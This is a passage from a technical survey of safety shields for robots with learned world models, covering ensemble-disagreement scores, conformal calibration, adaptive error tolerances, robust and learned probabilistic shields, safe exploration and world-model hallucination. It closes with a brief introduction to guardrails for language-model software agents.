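Suppose two networks' mean predictions for a car's position differ by 0.5 m. If each network gives a standard deviation of 0.1 m, D is 0.69, almost the maximum for two networks. If each gives 1 m, D is only 0.03, because the two distributions largely overlap. A score based only on the variance of the two means would be the same in both cases.

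### Setting the threshold

The threshold has a large effect on UNISafe's accuracy. In the experiment where the recordings never showed a car entering the failure region, UNISafe correctly classified 95 per cent of unsafe states and 93 per cent of safe states. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the figure for unsafe states fell to 43 per cent. Lowering it by 0.3 reduced the figure for safe states to 85 per cent.

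They set the threshold by *conformal prediction*, which Mootz and colleagues used to calibrate their shields. This method requires the held-out and new examples to be *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition.

Successive steps of a run are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Seo and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole recordings. For the block task described below, they did the following:

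1. They set aside 100 recordings and did not use them for training.
2. For each recording, they found the score that 95 per cent of its steps did not exceed.
3. They sorted the 100 results and used the 96th-lowest as the threshold.

The result for a new recording of the same kind is equally likely to have any of 101 ranks, and at 96 of them it does not exceed the threshold. So there is a probability of about 95 per cent that at least 95 per cent of the steps in the new recording will score at or below the threshold. Seo and colleagues allow some exceptions within each recording because otherwise a few noisy scores would raise the threshold so much that many unfamiliar transitions would score below it.

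This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data. It doesn't ensure that unfamiliar transitions will score above the threshold, because the held-out recordings contain none. Even random scores would satisfy the guarantee, but they would flag only about 5 per cent of unfamiliar transitions.

Mootz and colleagues instead limit how often unsafe actions are cleared, by setting their threshold with held-out unsafe actions. Their guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, which rejects more safe actions. But a limit of 2 per cent requires at least 49 recorded unsafe actions, whereas UNISafe is designed for failures that nobody has recorded.

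### Treating unfamiliar transitions as failures

Seo and colleagues include the disagreement in the margin that the reachability equation uses to calculate the safety value. If u is the disagreement about the transition that led to latent state z, and ε is the threshold, the new margin is

min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

where l(z) is the classifier's margin and κ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds ε.

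The equation carries negative margins back to earlier states, so the safety value becomes negative as soon as the robot can no longer avoid unfamiliar transitions. An alarm that only compared u with ε could come too late, when every available action leads somewhere unfamiliar. In the ramp example, if the ensemble disagrees about the impossible jump from C to the parking space, the parking space gets a negative margin, and the safety values of A, B and C correctly become negative too.

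At run time, the backup policy takes over if the disagreement about the proposed action exceeds ε or the safety value after the action is too low. In an extended version, the robot halts and asks for help if the disagreement about the backup policy's action is also too high. In a test with a Jenga tower, the shield kept working when the researchers changed the colour of the target block, but larger changes to the scene made the robot halt. Halting is reasonable for a robot arm, but a drone can't safely switch off in mid-air.

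### Results with UNISafe

UNISafe is most useful when the recordings contain few failures. In the experiment with a car and a circular obstacle, Seo and colleagues combined 1,000 expert drives with different numbers of random ones. The table shows each shield's *balanced accuracy*, the average of the proportion of safe states and the proportion of unsafe states that it classified correctly. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

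| Random drives | Latent safety filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 97% |

With 50 random drives, the ordinary latent safety filter classified 30 per cent of unsafe states as safe, while UNISafe did so for 5 per cent. The researchers also tested the backup policies from 181 difficult starting states, in which the car was heading for the obstacle but could still avoid it. UNISafe's backup policy kept the car safe in 82 per cent of them and the ordinary one in 63 per cent. Driving out of the recorded area was safe but unfamiliar, so during training the researchers switched off UNISafe's penalty there by using the car's true position, which a real robot would lack.

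In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 recordings of the task policy, including successes and failures. Seo and colleagues tested each shield from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Shield | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
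| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe, largest predicted variance | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |

The last two rows show variants that use other scores. One score is how much the networks' mean predictions vary, which doesn't separate chance from lack of knowledge. The other is the largest variance that any network predicts, which mainly reflects chance.

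According to the paper's text, standard UNISafe has the lowest failure rate, but the paper's table shows failures in 20 per cent of its runs and 18 per cent of the total-uncertainty variant's. With 1,000 runs each, this two-point difference could be due to chance. The variant also left 28 per cent of tasks unfinished, compared with 8 per cent for the standard version, and that difference is much too large to be due to chance. Taken at face value, these figures make the variant preferable only if one failure is worse than ten unfinished tasks, which would be true of injuring someone but isn't true of toppling a block.

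UNISafe also reduced failures in the same task with a policy trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations. This policy failed 44 per cent of the time without a shield, 51 per cent with the ordinary latent safety filter and 15 per cent with UNISafe. But UNISafe left 28 per cent of the tasks unfinished, compared with 4 per cent without a shield. In a version with different block sizes, weights and friction, the policy failed 58 per cent of the time without a shield, 62 per cent with the ordinary filter and 31 per cent with UNISafe. The ordinary filter had a slightly higher failure rate than no shield in both versions.

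Seo and colleagues also tried penalising uncertainty during training instead of adding a shield, by subtracting a multiple of the disagreement from the task policy's reward. The resulting policy failed 63 per cent of the time in the original task and 95 per cent in the varied one. Adding UNISafe reduced these figures to 26 and 36 per cent. A shield can replace an action regardless of its expected reward, even when progress on the task would outweigh an uncertainty penalty.

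A physical robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The world model learned from 720 recordings, 90 of which showed failures. The researchers replayed the actions from 50 attempts in which the tower had collapsed. With UNISafe, 8 per cent of the replays failed, compared with 82 per cent with the ordinary latent safety filter, even though that filter had a stricter safety threshold. Because all 50 original attempts had failed, these figures don't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good move. In a separate demonstration, UNISafe let a person controlling the arm tilt and pull the block freely, but intervened when the movements became erratic.

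### When the networks agree and are wrong

Disagreement is a useful warning only if it rises when the model is wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Biased Dreams* for Dreamer-type world models, the kind that UNISafe uses. They trained models for four simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure run, with five training runs per task and an ensemble of five networks in each run.

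The researchers chose the starting states with the lowest and highest disagreement and ran the world model for 50 steps from each. They executed the same actions in the real simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the true ones. The position error kept growing in runs from both familiar and unfamiliar states. Disagreement stayed low in the runs from familiar states, and in the runs from unfamiliar states it started high but soon fell to the same low level.

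Berger and colleagues suggest that the rollouts are drawn towards latent states that are common in the training data. All the networks have plenty of data about those states, so their predictions agree, even though the real system is in a different state. The car that jumped out of the purple rectangle in Seo and colleagues' experiment is an extreme example of a rollout returning to common states. The rollouts also overestimated the reward, perhaps because the most common states in the data came from successful behaviour.

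For comparison, Berger and colleagues examined a model that predicts measured positions and speeds directly instead of latent states. Its predictions became unstable when it started from an unfamiliar state, and disagreement stayed high, so the error was easy to detect. They suspect that the problem with latent states comes from how these models represent the world, and that a better measure of uncertainty would not solve it. Their evidence for the pull towards familiar states is mostly plots, and they describe this evidence as observations, not definitive findings.

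These experiments did not include a shield, and UNISafe has some protection against the problem. The reachability equation keeps the lowest margin on a path, so one transition with high disagreement makes the whole path count as unsafe, even if every later transition looks familiar. But this doesn't help when a rollout drifts from reality in small steps that each stay below the threshold, as seems to happen from familiar states.

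Cao and Bansal's slippery-car experiment shows that disagreement can miss even a large error in a single step. The ensemble's score hardly changed when the car entered the zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the recordings, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. On a map of the score over many positions and headings, the zone was not visibly different from its surroundings.

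This is possible because the ensemble calculates its score before the action takes effect, using only the latent state and the proposed action. If both are familiar, the networks make the same prediction, even if the car has just moved farther than expected. To detect such a change, a shield has to compare its predictions with what happens.

UNISafe can also reject actions that are unfamiliar but harmless. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) criticize it for this in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* and propose ACoFi, which adjusts the shield based on errors observed during operation.

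### Adjusting the tolerance during operation

ACoFi relies on *adaptive conformal inference*, a version of conformal prediction for data whose distribution may change. At each step, the method sets a tolerance q_t for the next error. Once the error is known, err_t is 1 if it exceeded the tolerance (a *miss*) and 0 otherwise. The method then updates a number α_t:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

The new tolerance is the 1 − α_{t+1} quantile of past errors. The designer accepts a proportion α of misses, and λ controls how quickly the tolerance adapts. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers α_t by 0.04 and each success raises it by 0.01. Misses therefore increase the tolerance, and α_t stays constant only if there are four successes for every miss.

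If α_t falls to zero or below, the tolerance becomes infinite and the next step can't be a miss. This limits the total number of misses. Adding up the updates over T steps, starting from α₁ = 0.2, gives

misses = 0.2T + (0.2 − α_{T+1})/0.05

Since α_{T+1} can't fall below −0.04, there are at most 0.2T + 4.8 misses. The standard theorem, which limits deviations in both directions, is looser. It states that the proportion of misses differs from α by at most

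r_T = (max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(Tλ)

which is 17/T for these settings. Neither result requires exchangeable data. But both concern only the average over a run, and a car needs only a few bad steps to crash.

ACoFi applies this method to the learned safety value as follows:

1. It calculates Q, the safety value of an action, before the action takes effect.
2. After the next observation, it calculates a second value R from the right-hand side of the discounted reachability equation, using the new latent state.
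3. It records the error Q − R if this is positive, and zero otherwise. Only overestimates of safety count.
4. It updates the tolerance and lets the task policy act only if the safety value of the next proposed action is high enough after subtracting the tolerance.

The guarantee is that, in the long run, the task policy's actions bring the learned safety value below the required minimum on at most a proportion α of all steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It covers only the learned safety value, not the true one. It also doesn't certify the backup policy, which may be unsafe itself.

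In their first test, a simulated car had to reach a goal past two obstacles, but its task policy ignored them. In some runs, the car's speed, steering or both varied randomly at every step, which had not happened during training. With both disturbances, the learned safety value was too low, on average, for 17.8 of about 600 steps without a shield, 3.4 with a fixed threshold and 2.4 with ACoFi. In undisturbed runs, the figures were 15.0, 1.2 and 0. ACoFi used the backup policy more often, but the car always reached the goal the required five times.

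A second test used a more complex simulated car that navigated by camera among fixed and movable obstacles. The learned value was too low on 287 of 1,000 steps without a shield and on 140 with a fixed threshold. With ACoFi, the number of such steps ranged from 54 at α = 0.5 to 20 at α = 0.1. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a shield, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and between 0.8 and 1.3 with ACoFi.

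These results depend on the learned safety value being right, because Huriot and colleagues use it both to control the car and to measure safety. If it wrongly classes a dangerous step as safe, their count of unsafe steps leaves that step out.

In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, ACoFi did not respond in time. The recorded error stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because R was at least as high as Q. These values, which both came from the same wrong model, indicated that the car was getting safer as it headed for the obstacle at a speed absent from the model's training data.

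### Measuring the prediction error itself

Cao and Bansal compare the world model's predictions directly with observations. At each step, the world model has already predicted a latent state ẑ_t, and the encoder computes another, z_t, from the new camera image and that prediction. The distance between them, e_t = ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖, is the prediction error. The shield uses past errors to decide how far the next prediction might be from the truth:

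1. It adds e_t to its record of errors.
2. It applies the update rule above, counting a miss if e_t exceeded q_t, and obtains a new tolerance q_{t+1}.
3. It predicts the next latent state ẑ_{t+1} for the task policy's proposed action.
4. It searches for the lowest safety value among all latent states within a radius of min{q_{t+1}, q_max} around that prediction.
5. If this value is above a threshold δ, the task policy acts. Otherwise the backup policy does.

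Suppose δ is 0.15, the predicted state has a safety value of 0.4, and the lowest value within the radius is −0.1. An ordinary latent safety filter allows the action, but this shield rejects it. When the model predicts accurately, the radius shrinks and the two shields make nearly the same decisions.

The search uses *projected gradient descent*. It starts from a latent state within the radius and repeatedly moves in the direction that lowers the safety value fastest. If a move goes beyond the radius, the search returns to the nearest point inside it.

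The limit q_max keeps the search from reaching latent states that correspond to no physical situation. Cao and Bansal calibrate it on whole recordings, as UNISafe does, but use prediction errors instead of disagreement. The shield uses the full radius q_max at the start of a run, before it has any prediction errors to use, so it starts out cautious and becomes less cautious if the predictions turn out to be accurate.

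The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone. The radius grew, the lowest safety value within it fell, and the backup policy steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

### What the coverage theorem guarantees

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. Let α_traj be the proportion of exceptions that the calibration allows within a recording, and α_cal the proportion of recordings that may have more exceptions than that. With probability at least 1 − α_cal,

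proportion of steps with e_t above the radius ≤ α + α_traj + r_T

The radius is the smaller of q_t and q_max, so an error that exceeds it exceeds at least one of the two. Adaptive conformal inference limits the proportion of steps with errors above q_t to α + r_T. The calibration limits the proportion with errors above q_max to α_traj, with probability at least 1 − α_cal. Adding the two limits gives the theorem.

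In the simulated robot-arm experiment, the settings were α = 0.2, α_traj = 0.1, α_cal = 0.05 and λ = 0.05. Under the theorem, the error can then exceed the radius on up to a fraction 0.3 + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps, which is 47 per cent for a run of 100 steps. On the physical robot, α_traj and α_cal were both 0.25. Over ten seconds, or 150 steps, the error could exceed the radius on up to 56 per cent of steps, and this limit holds with a probability of only 75 per cent.

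The theorem also requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration recordings. Cao and Bansal point out that the shield can violate this condition, because its recovery manoeuvres may not appear in the recordings. A slippery zone that was absent during calibration violates it too. The shield could still fail even if the true latent state always lay within the radius, because the learned safety value may be wrong there. The theorem therefore provides little assurance of safety, and the case for the method depends mainly on its experimental results.

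### Failures against unfinished tasks

In the main simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The researchers trained the world model on 3,000 recordings, including 1,286 failures. The task policy, trained by imitation, acted alone or with one of four shields: the ordinary latent safety filter, UNISafe, ACoFi, and Cao and Bansal's method. Some tests used the world model under normal conditions, so its only errors were those left over from training. In others, the researchers changed the length of the model's time steps or delayed its camera images by up to four steps.

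Under normal conditions, Cao and Bansal's shield had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the alternatives. In the altered tests, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi and the ordinary filter. UNISafe had even fewer failures in those tests, but it often left the task unfinished. Its ensemble's disagreement repeatedly rose above the threshold, so the backup policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. In the car experiment, by contrast, the disagreement had responded too little to the slippery zone. Cao and Bansal suspect that disagreement was more common with the arm because of contact between objects and the larger range of possible movements.

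Cao and Bansal's shield also left more tasks unfinished in the altered tests. It moved the arm back to a safe position, but the task policy had never learned to continue from there. They argue that an unfinished task is less serious than a failure, because the robot can try again but can't undo knocking over a vase. By that reasoning, UNISafe's lower failure rate could outweigh its stalling. Which shield is better depends on how harmful failures are and whether someone is available to help a stuck robot.

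Cao and Bansal tested four shields on a physical arm whose task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. For each shield, they replayed the actions from 20 failed and 20 successful attempts in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs.

- **Normal throws.** All four shields prevented many of the failures.
- **Sudden, forceful throws.** The ordinary filter and ACoFi prevented few failures. UNISafe and Cao and Bansal's shield prevented many, UNISafe because its ensemble recognized the throw as unfamiliar.
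- **Camera images delayed by ten steps, or two thirds of a second.** Cao and Bansal's shield prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative. The old images looked familiar, so the ensemble's disagreement stayed low, but the predictions no longer matched them.

Replays can't reproduce the stalling seen in the simulation, because the recorded actions continue whatever the shield does. Each condition had only 20 failed attempts, so small differences between shields would mean little, but the difference with delayed images was large.

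The search for the lowest safety value makes each check slower. Cao and Bansal's shield took an average of 39.6 milliseconds per step on a fast graphics card, compared with 17 to 18 milliseconds for the others. That was fast enough for the robot, which acted 15 times a second and so had 67 milliseconds per step. It would have been too slow at 30 actions a second, which leaves only 33 milliseconds per step.

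### Errors that appear too late

The shields that learn from observed errors can respond only after an error has occurred. This was soon enough in the slippery zone, because the car moved differently as soon as it entered. On the wet road from the braking example, however, the car moves exactly as the model predicts while it holds its speed, so the measured error is zero and the radius shrinks. The first error appears only when the shield brakes at 31 m, which is too late to stop. Braking briefly before then would have revealed the problem.

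An error can also stay hidden because the sensors don't show it or the encoder discards it. With the opaque bottle, for example, the predicted and observed images may match until the rice spills.

### Which nearby states are possible

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, discuss another weakness of measuring errors as distances between latent states. Latent states that are close together don't necessarily represent similar physical situations. A search within a fixed radius may therefore find a disaster that could not happen, causing the shield to reject a safe action.

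Their method, LUCID, looks for the worst outcome that is still plausible. In their example, a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may deliver the egg intact or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula. The robot can't observe the oil, but if the amount varied in the recordings, the world model has learned to predict a range of outcomes.

LUCID considers alternative predictions whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's own prediction is below a limit. The world model minimizes the same measure in training, so this measure reflects what the model has learned about possible transitions better than plain distance does. LUCID then excludes latent states that a separate test identifies as out of distribution. Conformal prediction determines the size of the remaining set. During training, an opponent chooses the worst outcome in this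 set at every step, and the backup policy learns to stay safe despite these choices.

Seo and Bajcsy illustrate why the exclusion is needed with a car whose steering sometimes turns the wrong way. Steering right to pass an obstacle is risky, because the car may turn left and hit it. Driving straight past is safe, because reversing a steering angle of zero changes nothing. But if the set includes impossible transitions, the opponent can make the car swerve into the obstacle even when it is steered straight, so the shield rejects a safe action.

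On a physical robot arm, the robust shield reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent. In a related experiment, the robot sampled several actions from its task policy and executed the one with the best worst-case outcome, which raised its success rate from 35 to 70 per cent.

LUCID prepares the shield before the world model makes a bad prediction, but it depends on the range of outcomes the model has learned. If every recording was made with the same amount of oil, the model will predict a narrow range, and the worst outcome in LUCID's set will probably be too mild for a spatula with more oil.

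## Improving the model near failure without causing failures

Engineers need data from near-failure situations to correct a world model's errors there, but a working shield keeps the system out of them. As the shield gets better at this, the model learns less about the situations in which the shield has to decide whether to block an action.

If the shield wrongly allows an unsafe action, that action eventually causes a failure, which enters the data. But a safe action that the shield wrongly blocks can stay blocked, because the system never tries it.

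Suppose a shield allows actions with an estimated risk of at most 5 per cent and estimates each risk from 20 trials. An action with a true risk of 3 per cent has a 12 per cent chance of failing at least twice in those trials. Its estimated risk is then at least 10 per cent, so the shield never allows it again and the estimate never changes. An action with a true risk of 10 per cent has a 39 per cent chance of failing at most once, in which case the shield allows it. Further use will eventually reveal the true risk, but it will also cause more failures.

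Some false alarms produce the data needed to correct the model. If the model assumes a car's brakes are weaker than they are, the shield intervenes too early, but each intervention applies the brakes and provides data on their actual strength. A false alarm persists when only the blocked action would reveal the error. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that a robot will slip on a type of floor it has never crossed, the shield keeps the robot off that floor, so the prediction is never tested.

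### Shields that learn the probabilities

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies a shield that must learn the risks while it is in use. Its designer specifies which states can follow each action, but not how probable they are. The program counts the outcomes, and every 1,000 episodes it re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield. The shield allows an action if the agent, acting as safely as possible afterwards, has at least a 95 per cent chance of avoiding failure for 100 steps. If no action meets this standard, the shield allows the safest one and any other within one percentage point of it.

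The researchers compare three ways of turning counts into probabilities. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, one of them a failure, and N trials have produced no failure.

- **Most likely value.** The estimate starts as if each outcome had already occurred nine times, so the risk is 9/(18 + N). It falls to 5 per cent after 162 trials.
- **Intervals with a guarantee.** Hoeffding's inequality gives intervals that all contain the true probabilities with 90 per cent confidence. If 1,000 transitions share the remaining 10 per cent equally, the upper limit on the risk takes about 2,000 trials to fall to 5 per cent, even if the estimate at the centre of the interval is zero.
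- **Intervals without a guarantee.** These start wide and narrow faster. If the upper limit starts at 1 with a weight of ten trials, it is 10/(10 + N), which reaches 5 per cent after 190 trials.

A *robust* shield uses the worst probabilities in the intervals, while an *optimistic* shield uses the best. If an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it.

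For the first 1,000 episodes, the shields using robust and most-likely estimates classed nearly every action as unsafe, so they mostly chose the safest actions available. Those using optimistic estimates classed almost every action as safe. After one or two updates, most of the shields could apply the 95 per cent standard most of the time in four of the five tasks, although the guaranteed intervals sometimes stayed too wide for this. Progress was slowest in the fifth task, where an aircraft had to avoid another that changed altitude at random.

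Brorholt and colleagues also measured the average total variation distance between the true and estimated transition probabilities. It fell most at the first update and changed little afterwards. The estimates kept improving along the agent's usual routes, but the average covers every state, including those the agent rarely visited. They don't consider a perfect estimate desirable, because obtaining one would require the agent to take dangerous actions repeatedly.

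More episodes don't necessarily correct a shield that is too cautious. A robust shield treats an action with too few trials the same as one with a known high risk. In one task, an ant had to get past a predator to reach a goal. The ant reached the goal along a few narrow paths when the shield used robust intervals, but almost never left the area around its starting point when the shield used the most-likely estimate.

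In the aircraft task, caution about the unknown did not even make the final policy safer. The agent found an imperfect route early and used it often, which narrowed the intervals there. The robust shield then kept the agent on that route because the alternatives had wider intervals, even if one of them was safer. Optimistic shields let the agent try more of the alternatives.

Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent, with probability 0.05 at each step, pick at random from all actions, including those the shield would refuse. When they restricted this exploration to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying new ones after the shield had approved a route, and in two of the five tasks it missed better routes. But with unrestricted exploration, the agent takes about five random actions that the shield doesn't check in a 100-step episode, so the method is acceptable only for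 systems that can tolerate some failures during training.

In a task where the agent collected rewards near a gravity well, the final policy crashed in 99.2 per cent of episodes without a shield and earned a reward of 30.35. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, it crashed in 4.5 per cent and earned 19.86. With the learned shield, it crashed in 3.9 per cent and earned 8.27. The learned shield was about as safe as the one computed from the true probabilities, but the agent earned less than half as much with it.

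Updating the shield more often didn't reliably help. In the ant task, the final failure rate was 9.7 per cent with updates every 250 episodes and 4.0 per cent with updates every 2,000, and the more frequent updates also led to a much lower reward. Perhaps the early updates restricted exploration before the agent had collected enough data. In the gravity task, frequent updates eliminated failures but reduced the reward from 12.92 to −2.32. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually making it stricter, which resembles the schedule He and colleagues used for their latent shield.

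### Exploring with a guaranteed way back

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, explore without any unchecked actions. They use a Gaussian process, as some robust shields do, to define a set of plausible dynamics: all the functions that stay within the model's error bands. With high probability, this set always contains the true dynamics. Each exploratory plan has to meet two conditions:

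- Under every plausible dynamics, the system stays safe and ends in a region known to be safe.
- Under at least one plausible dynamics, the system passes through a state and action where the error band is wider than a threshold.

The method is thus pessimistic about safety and optimistic about where it can learn something. The system may miss its target because the real dynamics may differ from the planned ones, but it learns something either way.

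Suppose there is no noise and each step multiplies an existing deviation by at most L. If the model's error is at most ε_c everywhere along the path, the real and planned paths differ by at most ε_c(1 + L + … + Lʰ⁻¹) after h steps. A larger difference means the model's error exceeded ε_c somewhere along the path, and the system has just recorded data there. Otherwise, the system has passed close to the intended place, where the band is almost as wide as at the intended place itself.

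The plan has to target a band wider than ε_c to allow for that distance. With L = 1.1 and a horizon of ten steps, the sum in brackets is 15.9. If ε_c is 0.01 and the band's width changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, the threshold is 0.01 + 0.5 × 15.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.09, so the system must look for places where the uncertainty is about nine times the tolerance.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the system never violates a constraint and exploration ends after a finite number of rounds. Halving ε_c at least quadruples their bound on that number. By the end, the model is accurate enough to confirm the safety of any policy that is safe by a chosen margin and connected to a known safe policy by a continuous series of safe policies.

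That last condition excludes some safe behaviour. Suppose a motorcycle approaches a ditch with a ramp in front of it. It can safely stop before the ramp or jump the ditch at full speed, but at any speed in between it lands in the ditch. Gradual exploration that starts from stopping can therefore never reach the full-speed jump.

Learning the dynamics everywhere is often wasteful, so a second algorithm, SageDynX, explores only as far as the task requires. It compares the highest reward possible under any plausible dynamics with the reward the system can guarantee under all of them, and stops exploring when the two are close. It replans as soon as it has new measurements, without first returning to the safe region, but always keeps a verified way back to it. Prajapat and colleagues report that, in tests with a racing car and a drone subject to aerodynamic effects, SageDynX quickly reached near-optimal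 behaviour while remaining safe.

A shield has to predict where failure begins but not what happens afterwards, so the system can collect the data it needs without failing. But this requires strong assumptions. The system must start in a region where a known controller keeps it safe under all plausible dynamics. It must measure its state directly, with bounded noise, and the noise limits how small the safety margin can be. The designer must also know a bound on how irregular the dynamics are. A patch of ice with a sharp edge could break this assumption, because measurements on the dry road beside it would make the error band too narrow on the ice.

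### Finding the gaps in a large world model

World models that predict images come without such error bands, but they can still give some indication of where they need more data. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, use *hallucination* for a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. They trained a model with 350 million parameters, similar in design to Dreamer, on recordings of 200 simulated control tasks and found three forms of hallucination:

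- The model misrepresents the present scene. It may reconstruct an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data, before it has simulated a single step.
- The prediction hardly depends on the action.
- Something impossible happens during the rollout. In the game Pong, for example, a ball that has left play jumps back, much like the simulated car that jumped out of the purple rectangle.

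Hansen and Wang argue that all three come from gaps in the data. They predict hallucination with three scores that need no labels and no extra networks. For the first, they turn the predicted latent state into an image, encode that image again and measure how much the latent state has changed. The second measures how much a prediction still changes during the model's last refinement steps. The third compares predictions generated from different random noise. Fast scenes raise all three scores, so they divide each by the amount of motion.

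On 9,000 held-out sequences, each score had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with rollout error. The scores ranked cases where the action had too little effect above other cases 87 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the amount of motion alone. They ranked rollouts that diverged from reality above others 92 to 94 per cent of the time. But the amount of motion alone did so 93 per cent of the time, so the scores added almost nothing for that form of hallucination.

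Hansen and Wang tried two ways of closing the gaps, the first of which needs no new data. The 20 tasks with the most data supplied 26 per cent of all images and the 20 with the least only 0.7 per cent, so the researchers continued training with every task equally likely to be sampled. This improved the rollouts by 0.88 decibels on average, or about 18 per cent less squared error. Rebalancing can't help with situations that no recording covers.

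The other way is to collect new data where the model is likely to hallucinate. The program simulates many candidate action sequences, executes the one with the highest hallucination score and plans again after 16 steps. Hansen and Wang compared this with other sources of data on ten new tasks, with 50 new runs per task from each source. The table shows how much better the predicted images were than a repeat of the last real image, and how well a planner performed, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it used the model.

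| Source of new data | Image prediction | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.28 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.23 |
| Runs chosen by hallucination score | +3.0 dB | 0.33 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 dB | 0.36 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.36 |

Each task score comes from only three episodes, so small differences mean little. Still, data from random actions improved the images almost as much as the targeted data did, but didn't improve the planner's score. Hansen and Wang explain that a task depends on a narrow range of situations, which random actions may not cover. A shield depends on an even narrower range, close to failure, but these experiments didn't measure safety.

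The search for hallucinations also doesn't account for danger. That is harmless in a simulator, but on a physical robot it could cause the failures the shield should prevent. The program could consider only plans that pass a pessimistic safety check like that of Prajapat and colleagues, but such a check needs reliable error bands. The search may also miss errors that don't show up in the scores, like the drift Berger and colleagues found in rollouts where their ensemble's predictions agreed.

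*MEND* (2026) describes a less active method that logs suspicious predictions and later uses them to fine-tune the world model. If the system carried out the action, engineers can compare the prediction with the real outcome. If the shield refused the action, there is no real outcome to learn from, so the log can only show where the model needs data.

### Failures from simulation

A world model might generate failures when real ones must be avoided. Prophet, the video model in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, generates realistic failures, but this doesn't establish that a model can do so after training only on successes. Only Prophet's final training, on one dataset, was limited to successes. It had previously trained on more than 31 million sampled trajectories from several robot datasets. One of these, DROID, labels each recording as a success or not, according to Hansen and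 Wang's comparison of datasets, so it presumably includes failures. For another set of tasks, the final training included runs by an imperfect policy. Prophet may therefore have transferred failures in its training data to new objects and scenes.

Indirect evidence suggests that Prophet's simulated failures are informative. The researchers trained three robot policies inside Prophet while a second model judged whether each simulated attempt had succeeded. On a physical arm, the policies' average success rates over four tasks rose by 25 to 30 percentage points. If Prophet had shown success whatever a policy did, the judgements would have given the policies nothing to learn from. But a policy can improve even if Prophet gets some outcomes wrong.

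Image sharpness is a poor guide to whether a predicted outcome is right. Standard measures of image quality differed only slightly between a rollout in which the robot closed a drawer and one in which it left the drawer partly open. Comparing the motion in the predicted and real videos showed the difference clearly. Across several versions of the world models in one task, the accuracy of the predicted motion had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the improvement in policies trained with those models.

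Failures generated by a model can help train a backup policy or a failure classifier, but they can't correct the model's dynamics. If the model wrongly assumes that a car brakes at 7 m/s² on a wet road, every crash it generates will start from the wrong distance. Correcting the model requires outcomes from another source, such as the separate simulator that Xu and colleagues used.

People can also prevent failures while a robot collects data, but the model can learn to predict their help. While recording data for the physical arm, operators occasionally moved an object in the middle of a run, and Prophet sometimes predicted similar adjustments by itself. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* presents this as a sign of the model's fidelity, but in a shield it could lead to an unsafe action being cleared. If someone caught every falling glass during the recordings, the model could learn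 that falling glasses stop in mid-air, and the shield would let the robot drop one when nobody is there to catch it. To avoid this, engineers can end each recording when a person intervenes and label it as a failure.

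## Simulated checks for software agents built on language models

Language models can operate a computer by reading the screen and then clicking, typing or calling tools, such as a function that sends an email. Some of their mistakes do harm only later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to get a Python project running and tried to change the operating system's Python version. This would solve the immediate problem, but it can break other programs that rely on the old version, and repairing them can mean reinstalling the system.

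Researchers call a shield for a software agent built on a language model a *guardrail*. A simulated check for such an agent has the same four parts as one for a robot, but different things serve as those parts.

| Part of the check | Robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Sensor readings or a latent state | A screenshot or a text list of screen elements, plus recent steps |
| Effects of an action | Equations of motion or a learned world model | A language model's description of what will change, or a latent state computed from text |
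| Later actions | A backup policy or the task policy | Usually not simulated |
| Test for failure | A set of unsafe states or a learned margin | Written rules applied by a language model, or a classifier trained on labelled runs |

A shield usually can't prove that a state is recoverable for a computer connected to the internet, because nobody has an invariant set or a backup policy proven to reach one. If an action fails the check, the agent stops or tries something else. Stopping is often safer for a software agent than for a drone, because a half-written document stays as it is. But if the agent has already created a public link to a confidential file, the file remains exposed after the agent stops.

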